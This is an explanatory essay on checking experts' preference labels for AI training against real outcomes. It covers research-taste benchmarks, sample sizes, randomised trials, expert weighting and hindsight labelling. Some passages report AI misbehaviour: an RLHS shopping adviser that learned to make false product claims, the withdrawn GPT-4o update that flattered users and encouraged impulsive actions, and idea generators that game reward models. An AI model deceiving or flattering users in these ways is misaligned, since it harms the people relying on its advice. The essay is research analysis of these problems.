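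Testing the labels on past cases is quickest because the outcomes already exist, but the raters may know them. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* suggests using researchers from other subfields who haven't heard what worked. These researchers would be less expert, though, so a poor score from them might not mean that specialists would do poorly. The available records may also measure the wrong thing. For example, *TastyBench* scores judgments about papers by how fast the papers gathered citations, a measure its authors suspect is flawed.

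| | Carry out both | Wait | Use past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | As long as the work takes | As long as the outcome takes | Almost none |
| Main cost | Doing everything twice | Delay | Finding cases that raters don't know |
| Main danger | Someone carries out a good option badly | The unused option's result stays unknown | Raters know or guess the result |
| Suits | Programs, messages, small experiments | Forecasts | Fields with good records |

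Researchers sometimes make their own answer key instead. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had an AI system write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, then collected 1,530 comparisons from practising attorneys. The attorneys picked the document intended to be better 67% of the time. That is well above chance, but it only shows that attorneys noticed what the researchers had told the AI to change, not that the better document would have helped a client.

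In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Russell Yang considered using court results, such as which side's brief the judge cited more. But that side may have had stronger facts, or a judge who was already sympathetic. A law firm could control for this by writing two acceptable drafts for each case and tossing a coin to decide which to file.

### TasteVal and TASTE

Two benchmarks from 2026 with similar names show the difference between scoring against preferences and scoring against results. In the earlier one, *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers score AI-written research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and revise their scores. The answer key contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly and confidently preferred one proposal to the other. Other researchers agreed with the key 77% of the time, and the best AI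 model agreed 60% of the time.

The 77% that Baig and colleagues call accuracy is a measure of agreement, because nobody carried out the proposals. Discussion, together with keeping only the most confident judgments, raised agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%. The discussions may have corrected mistakes, or the more persuasive researcher may have won. To find out which, someone would have to carry out the proposals whose scores changed.

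*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes the same point about TASTE and introduces a test scored on results. The person or AI model being tested gets a research problem, such as choosing the best text for training a small language model, and 40 hours of computing time on one powerful chip. They decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same AI assistant writes all the code for everyone, so programming skill gives no advantage. The final score comes from data that the person or model being tested never sees.

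Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for eight such problems and compared models with the best human attempt on each. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 gets a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. By this measure, it showed better judgment on average than the best expert on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

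The multiplier scores a whole series of decisions, so it can't show which of them were good, and it doesn't measure experiments that nobody chose to run. In Kanke's study, every option got a result, but no human took part. A test of expert labels would need both human judgments and a result for every option.

One part of TasteVal is closer to scoring single judgments. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing earlier results from the same project. Their predictions were compared with two simple rules, "same as last time" and "same as the best so far", which had average errors of 0.608 and 0.561. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran 24 experiments nine times each to see how much the results varied by chance, and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. The best models' error was about halfway between that limit and the error of the first rule.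 A clinic could similarly send some pairs of reminders a second time to see how often the "winner" changes.

These problems give unusually quick and clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, one model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four problems this could be chance. Judgment that looks good on problems where progress is easy to measure may be worse on other problems.

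### How many pairs does a test need?

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test would detect a real difference four times in five, and would report a difference that doesn't exist only one time in twenty. To tell an expert with true accuracy *p* from someone who guesses, the number of pairs needed is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

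The numerator allows for luck, and the denominator is the size of the difference. Halving the difference therefore makes the test about four times as large:

| Expert's true accuracy | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

Most existing tests are smaller than this. A test with 50 pairs, as in the study of web professionals, would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a true accuracy of 60%. With TASTE's 92 pairs, the chance is about one in two, which is why the best model's 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. The table assumes that the pairs are unrelated, but some proposals in TASTE appear in ten pairs. Adding raters doesn't solve the problem, because if ten experts each label the same 20 pairs, their 200 labels are still tested against only 20 outcomes.

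Comparing an expert with a good rule takes many more pairs. Suppose the expert is right 62% of the time and the rule 58%, and they disagree on 30% of pairs. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so for the expert to finish 4 points ahead, the rule must be right in 13 of every 30 disagreements and the expert in 17, or 56.7%. Putting 0.567 into the formula gives about 440 disagreements, which requires about 1,470 labelled pairs.

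Only those 440 pairs need outcomes, though. On the rest, the expert and the rule are either both right or both wrong, so the results can't change which is ahead. This makes the test much cheaper, because labels usually cost far less than outcomes. To estimate the expert's overall accuracy, a researcher also has to check a random sample of the other pairs.

The time and money needed depend mostly on who carries out the options. Even the smaller test of 194 pairs requires trying 388 research ideas. Researchers in Si and colleagues' experiment needed 103 hours per idea, so 388 ideas would take about 40,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work for one person. Kanke's AI systems proposed and ran experiments for about $3 each when a single model did the proposing, so 388 experiments would cost about $1,200. But those experiments were tiny, and the systems had at most 45 minutes to program and run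 each one.

Noisy outcomes further increase the number of pairs needed. Suppose about 80% of the clinic's patients attend, one reminder is truly better by 1 percentage point, and each version goes to 1,000 patients. The worse reminder will then show higher attendance about 29% of the time. An expert who picks the truly better reminder 60% of the time would appear to be right 54% of the time, and the clinic would need about 1,100 pairs instead of 194.

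### When only one option can be used

A hospital can't send the same patient home on two different discharge plans, so if it always follows the expert's choice, it never learns what the other plan would have done. It can solve part of this problem by choosing between the plans at random.

For each patient, the AI system writes two plans that the hospital considers safe. An expert records which one they think is better for that patient. The hospital then follows the expert's choice for a random half of the patients and the other plan for the rest, without telling the staff which plan the expert preferred. After 30 days, researchers compare how many patients in each group had to return to the hospital.

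If 12% come back when the hospital used the expert's choice and 15% when it didn't, following the expert prevents three readmissions per 100 patients. To detect that difference with the usual 80% power, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.12 \times 0.88 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{(0.15 - 0.12)^2} \approx 2{,}030$$

patients, or about 4,060 in total. Randomisation makes the groups alike except for luck, so the difference measures what the expert's choices are worth on average.

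It still can't show whether any single label was right. A patient who stays well on the chosen plan might have stayed well on the other one too. The same trial result could even come from two very different experts:

| What would happen to the patient | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted on either plan | 12% | 5% |
| Readmitted only on the rejected plan | 3% | 10% |
| Readmitted only on the chosen plan | 0% | 7% |
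| Not readmitted on either plan | 85% | 78% |

In both columns, 12% of patients come back on the chosen plan and 15% on the rejected one, so the trial could not distinguish the two experts however many patients it enrolled. Yet the first expert never picks the worse plan, while the second picks it for 7 of every 17 patients for whom the choice matters, and so is right for only 59% of them.

The hospital also needs a rival rule here to compare with the expert, such as "always choose the home visit." If one plan always includes a home visit, home visits help everyone, and the expert always picks them, the expert's choices would do well without any insight into individual patients. To check for this, researchers can look only at patients for whom the expert and the rule disagree. If they disagree on 30% of patients and the readmission rates are again 12% and 15%, experts would have to label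 about 13,500 patients to find the 4,060 needed for the trial.

Researchers have similarly judged AI preferences by their average effect. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) built models that choose which of many candidate solutions an AI research system should spend its computing time on. The system's average score on a set of research tasks was 0.684 without a model, 0.711 with one version, and 0.729 with a version that could also run small pilot experiments. These scores measure the combined effect of the choices, so they can't be used to tell which ones helped.

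A company could likewise train language models on different experts' labels and compare the results. Frick and colleagues did this with nine reward models, and say cost kept them from testing more. Liu and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to assess one rater this way, because companies mix each person's labels with many other people's before training. Testing the labels directly avoids that problem.

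### Giving better forecasters more weight

Many labels will never have an outcome to be tested against, but a company might still use the ones that do to decide which experts' other labels to trust. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method of this kind, called the classical model, in the 1980s for questions such as how likely a nuclear accident is.

Experts answer the questions that matter and calibration questions that the organisers can score. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which used the method to study food poisoning, the ideal calibration question has an answer that nobody knows yet but will become known later. Organisers can also use past cases. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* asked experts about past price changes that only the analysts knew.

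For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. Typically there should be a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the high one. Over 20 calibration questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about this pattern:

| Where the true value falls | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
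| Below the low value | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between low and middle | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Between middle and high | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Above the high value | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The first part of the score, statistical accuracy, is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from the expected pattern by at least as much as the expert being scored did. It is about 0.97 for Expert A. It is about 0.00001 for Expert B, whose ranges were far too narrow and missed the truth 11 times instead of the expected two. The second part, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two parts, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off.

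Calibration affects an expert's weight far more than informativeness does. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* explains that informativeness changes slowly and that a factor of two is a very noticeable difference. Even if Expert B were twice as informative as Expert A, A's better calibration would still give A about 35,000 times as much weight. Poor calibration is common. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate.

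Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that the weighted combination of experts did better than an equal-weight combination in all but one of those studies. But this comparison favours the method, because it used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. A true test would use the questions the organisers cared about, but the answers to those questions seldom become known.

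Researchers therefore use some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise”*, by researchers who had used the method, cites the results as strong support for it. This is better evidence, but both sets still consist of questions that someone chose because they could be scored.

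Weighting may also add less than the method's other features. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared several ways of getting a single best estimate from a group. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights improved on combining their middle values with equal weights by 46%. Adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%, so most of the gain came from asking experts how uncertain they were.

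Sceptics doubt that weighting experts' judgments is worth the trouble, as the title of *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment: Do Good Things Come to Those Who Weight?* suggests. The hardest part is finding scorable questions that require the same expertise as the unscorable ones. Cooke and two colleagues found in 1988 that experts' results on general-knowledge questions didn't predict their results in their own field. Likewise, a specialist who predicts clinic attendance well may be no better than others at judging answers about medication.

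Nobody seems to have applied Cooke's method to preference labels, which are choices rather than quantities. A simple version would weight each vote by the rater's accuracy. If raters' mistakes are unrelated, the best weight for a rater with accuracy *a* is the natural logarithm of *a*/(1 − *a*). A rater who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first rater's vote counts more than three times as much as the second's.

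These weights are only as reliable as the accuracy estimates they are based on. If a company scores each rater on 20 pairs, a rater with a true accuracy of 60% will do better than one with 70% about one time in five. Equal weights are safer until each rater has many more scored pairs, except for raters whose scores are too low to be explained by bad luck.

### What can no outcome test?

Baig and colleagues recorded researchers' discussions and sorted their disagreements by cause. In 23% of cases, the researchers expected different things to happen, such as how widely a technique would work. Outcomes could settle many of those disagreements. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, which closer reading can fix. But in 21%, they valued importance, novelty and ease differently, or combined them differently, and carrying out the proposals wouldn't show who was right.

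Outcomes also can't settle every question about tone and fairness. The clinic can test whether a kind tone brings in more patients, but not whether patients deserve courtesy even if it doesn't. Results can also show that one reminder raises attendance among patients with cars and lowers it among those without, but they can't determine whether the clinic should accept that trade.

Outcome scores can penalise experts for good values. Suppose that in 10 of 100 pairs, one reminder falsely threatens that patients will permanently lose their place, and the threat works. A specialist who rejects all ten threats and is right on 70% of the other 90 pairs scores 63%. That looks like worse judgment than 70%, although the specialist may have known that the threats would work. As with bail decisions, the remedy is to ask for the prediction separately and score only that.

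Some factual predictions can't be tested in practice. If one kind of answer leads to serious harm once in 100,000 uses and another does so twice, a trial would need more than two million uses of each kind to detect the difference. Other outcomes come too late. As Baig and colleagues note, much AI safety research concerns risks from future systems, so there is often no result to compare a judgment with.

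## Should labels be collected after the outcome instead of before it?

If experts are often bad at predicting which AI answer will turn out better, a company could wait for the outcome instead. A foresight label is a preference someone gives before the consequences are known, and a hindsight label is one someone gives after seeing them. The company can show raters what happened and then ask which answer was better, or it can choose the better answer from the outcome alone, without raters.

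### Showing raters the consequences

*RLHS* tests the first approach with an AI shopping adviser. In each conversation, a customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and either picks one of three products or buys nothing. The adviser can see a table of each product's price and features. The customer can't see the features and has to ask about them. The researchers define the customer's true utility as

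$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the feature} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the cheapest 8K television costs \$1,000 and the customer buys another one for \$1,250, the utility is 0.8.

A second language model played the customer. After making its choice, it compared two such conversations and picked the one with the better service. The researchers trained one adviser on comparisons made right after the choice, and the other on comparisons made once the customer had learned whether the product had the required feature.

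Training the adviser on immediate ratings raised customer satisfaction but made the advice much worse. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rating reached 0.97 while average utility fell to −0.71. No purchase can score below −1, so at least 71% of customers must have bought a product without the feature they needed. In one conversation, the adviser said that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The adviser trained with simulated consequences had a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher average utility, 0.18. A training method that skips the reward model produced the same pattern, with average utilities of −0.51 for immediate ratings and 0.18 for simulated consequences.

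The researchers then tested both kinds of adviser on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios and randomly assigning each person to one adviser. People rated the adviser after making their choice. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement and decided whether to keep it. Finally, everyone rated the adviser again.

| | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained with simulated consequences |
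|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have thought the two advisers equally good. The study was artificial, since the researchers assigned the features people shopped for and the advisers' answers were written in advance. But those conditions were the same for both advisers, so they don't explain the difference.

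An immediate rating depends partly on the customer's guess about the product, and the adviser can inflate that guess. The simulated consequences come from a model that doesn't receive the conversation as input, so false claims can't make a product look better than it is. The adviser can still affect the result by changing what the customer buys, which is the influence it should have. The researchers argue that this protection works even if the simulator is inaccurate, because what the adviser tells the customer can't cause the simulator's errors.

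A simulator can still be wrong even if the adviser can't mislead it. If it overrates expensive brands, the adviser will learn to recommend them, perhaps without any deception. When the researchers used a much weaker simulator, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, but this was an easy test because the simulator mostly had to report whether a product had a listed feature. It couldn't look up whether gentle exercise will help a particular patient's back. It would have to predict that, and its prediction might be no better than the doctor's prediction it was meant to replace.

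Real consequences would avoid this problem, but the researchers chose simulation partly because it is hard to justify giving people bad advice just to see what happens. Real consequences also involve luck, which played no part in the shopping experiment. Raters who learn that a patient died may mark down good advice, as Baron and Hershey's students did with the heart operation.

### Letting the result choose the winner

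The second approach removes the rater's opinion. Wen and colleagues, whose human specialists did no better than guessing, also trained a language model on 6,000 pairs of past research ideas, each labeled with the idea that had worked better. Every pair in the test included an idea published after the model's training data ended. The model's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 77%.

An AI system collected the labels from tables of results in published papers. It compared only ideas tested in the same paper, because test conditions may differ between papers. Students then checked the test pairs, and the share of wrong labels found in spot checks fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the fourth. Nobody checked the training pairs this way, so the model improved despite learning from some wrong labels.

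The rise to 77% may overstate how much the model learned about research. Wen and colleagues showed the model each pair in both orders and marked it wrong if its two answers disagreed. Guessing separately each time would score only 25%. The original model's 51.9% was already better than that kind of guessing, and some of the improvement may have come from learning to answer consistently.

The model was about as accurate when the older idea had won, so it wasn't simply picking the newer one. It also lost little accuracy when the researchers added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. They then tested it on 33 unpublished comparisons between a new idea and an established method, using results from Si and colleagues' experiment. It was right on 21 (64%). Its true accuracy on such ideas could plausibly be between 47% and 78%, so this test can't rule out guessing.

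Many ideas have no published test score that could serve as a label. *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model for research ideas on 19,670 labeled pairs. Of the labels, 5,487 came from citation counts, 8,697 from peer review, and 5,486 from automatic methods, such as deliberately weakening one idea. Only the citation counts record what happened after publication, since reviewers' decisions are themselves expert judgments.

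The test included pairs of similar papers released within three months of each other, one of which had gathered citations at least twice as fast as the other. The model picked that paper 72.4% of the time, compared with 60.6% for SciJudge, the best of 23 other systems. SciJudge was trained on citations, which evidently did little to help it predict reviewers' decisions, since it identified the accepted paper only 51.6% of the time.

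Citation counts also depend on fame. Xin and colleagues removed identifying names from the test ideas, so the model couldn't favour a famous laboratory by name. But if famous laboratories attract more citations for equally good work, the labels still reflect that advantage, and a model can learn to prefer the subjects and methods those laboratories favour. Xin and colleagues warn that their data may reflect biases in how papers accumulate citations.

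A model trained on outcomes still has to judge new ideas from their descriptions, so its scores are still forecasts. If a company trains an idea generator to get high scores from it, the generator may learn to write promising descriptions instead of finding better ideas, much as the shopping adviser learned to make products sound better. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite in 10 of 26 pairs. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but only carrying them out would show which. A company that uses such a model would therefore need to keep testing some of the ideas it scores highly and adding the results to the training data.

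### Are lucky outcomes worse than shared mistakes?

A single outcome can be a worse label than an expert's opinion. If luck makes the worse option win 40% of the time, an outcome label is right only 60% of the time, and a good expert could easily beat that. But averaging over many cases tends to cancel out luck, and it doesn't correct a mistake that experts share.

Suppose researchers match 100 pairs of similar patients with back pain, and one patient in each pair follows advice to exercise while the other follows advice to rest. If the patient who exercises has a 60% chance of doing better in each pair, there is about a 97% chance that exercise will do better in more than half of the pairs, so a model trained on the results will probably learn to favor exercise. If 90 of 100 experts wrongly prefer rest, a model trained on their labels will learn to favor rest.

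When there are too few cases, luck can make outcomes poor feedback for training a forecasting model. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested this with school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model got feedback based on the correct answer. Another got feedback based on a random yes or no, with the correct answer used as the percentage chance of a yes. After 512 problems, the first model was right about 75% of the time and the second about 65%, which was no better than the roughly 67.5% reached by a model that got feedback only on the format of its answers.

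Levy also trained models on real questions whose outcomes were known, and the models ended up giving every event a 50% chance. Using prediction-market prices as the labels worked much better. But market prices are foresight labels, because they are forecasts by the crowd, which has a good record. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that other researchers discovered a flaw in the training method that weakens the results for outcome labels.

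More data and a better method can overcome some of the noise. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a fairly small model on 10,000 prediction-market questions and 100,000 automatically generated ones. On 1,265 later questions, its Brier score was 0.190 when they combined seven forecasts per question. The original model scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the market price scored 0.151.

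A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, but the training method can undo that if it changes the scores before the model learns from them. A standard method rescales the rewards on each question, which makes very large errors count for less than they should. With that method, 39% of the model's forecasts were in the top or bottom tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 100%. Without the rescaling, 8% were in those ranges.

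A model can also outscore another model and still forecast poorly. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on 2,113 questions with known outcomes, letting it search for evidence published before each forecast. On 265 new questions it scored 0.254 (lower is better), just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, at about a twentieth of the cost. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than either model. Training did improve the model's calibration, cutting the average gap between its stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points.

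Many questions also take weeks or months to resolve. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) avoid the wait by having an AI judge score the forecaster's reasoning. Without knowing the outcome, the judge checks, for example, whether the forecaster used reliable sources and had a good reason for each change in probability. Training on these scores improved the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on one set of 229 questions and from 0.162 to 0.147 on another set of 126. Human forecasters scored 0.134 on the second set.

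Chai and colleagues also object that scoring by outcomes rewards lucky guesses. They examined 150 forecasts on 30 questions and found that forecasts with errors in their reasoning picked the right outcome about as often as those without. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But the result could also mean that the errors they looked for don't matter much for accuracy, and 30 questions are too few to tell. Their best evidence for scoring the reasoning is that doing so led to better forecasts, which they could establish only by waiting for outcomes. A company could likewise use quick expert judgments for training and slower outcomes to check whether those judgments help.

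### When the early outcome is the wrong one

Judging an answer after a week can be as misleading as judging it in advance if the important consequences take a year. *RLHS* proves that a rater who sees more of the future makes choices closer to those of someone who sees all of it. How quickly their choices converge depends on how much the distant future matters. If each week counts for γ times as much as the week before, the share of the total weight that lies ahead after *n* weeks is γ<sup>n</sup>. After 20 weeks, that share is 12% if γ is 0.9 but 82% if γ is 0.99, so in the second case a rater who waited 20 weeks could still easily prefer the wrong answer.

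OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after relying on early results. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's training included a new reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. A small group of users tried the new version before release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the favourable user tests.

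The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release and said launching it was "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The user test measured a real outcome, whether people liked the model, but did not measure whether its answers were good for them.

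This one case doesn't show that expert testers generally predict harm better than user tests do. The testers didn't explicitly identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. To know how much weight to give their unease, the company would have to record it before every launch and count the false alarms.

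### What expert foresight is still needed for

Some harms have to be judged before they happen. Before releasing its most capable models, OpenAI checks whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or create a biological weapon. Collecting labels after the outcome would mean publishing two answers about a dangerous virus and waiting to see which one led to an outbreak, which nobody could responsibly do. Instead, a biologist has to read both answers and judge which would help an attacker more. A simulator could assist, but someone would have to build it from the same kind of expert knowledge, with no real attacks to check it against.

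Experts' warnings can be worth acting on even when they are usually wrong. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let testers' concerns block a launch even when user tests look good. If a harmful launch is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, it makes sense to delay whenever the chance of harm is above about 5%, so a tester whose warnings are right one time in ten would be worth listening to. For mild harms, a company can use past launches to estimate how often warnings are right. For the most serious harms, it has few or no past cases, so it has to decide how far to trust the experts without such an estimate.
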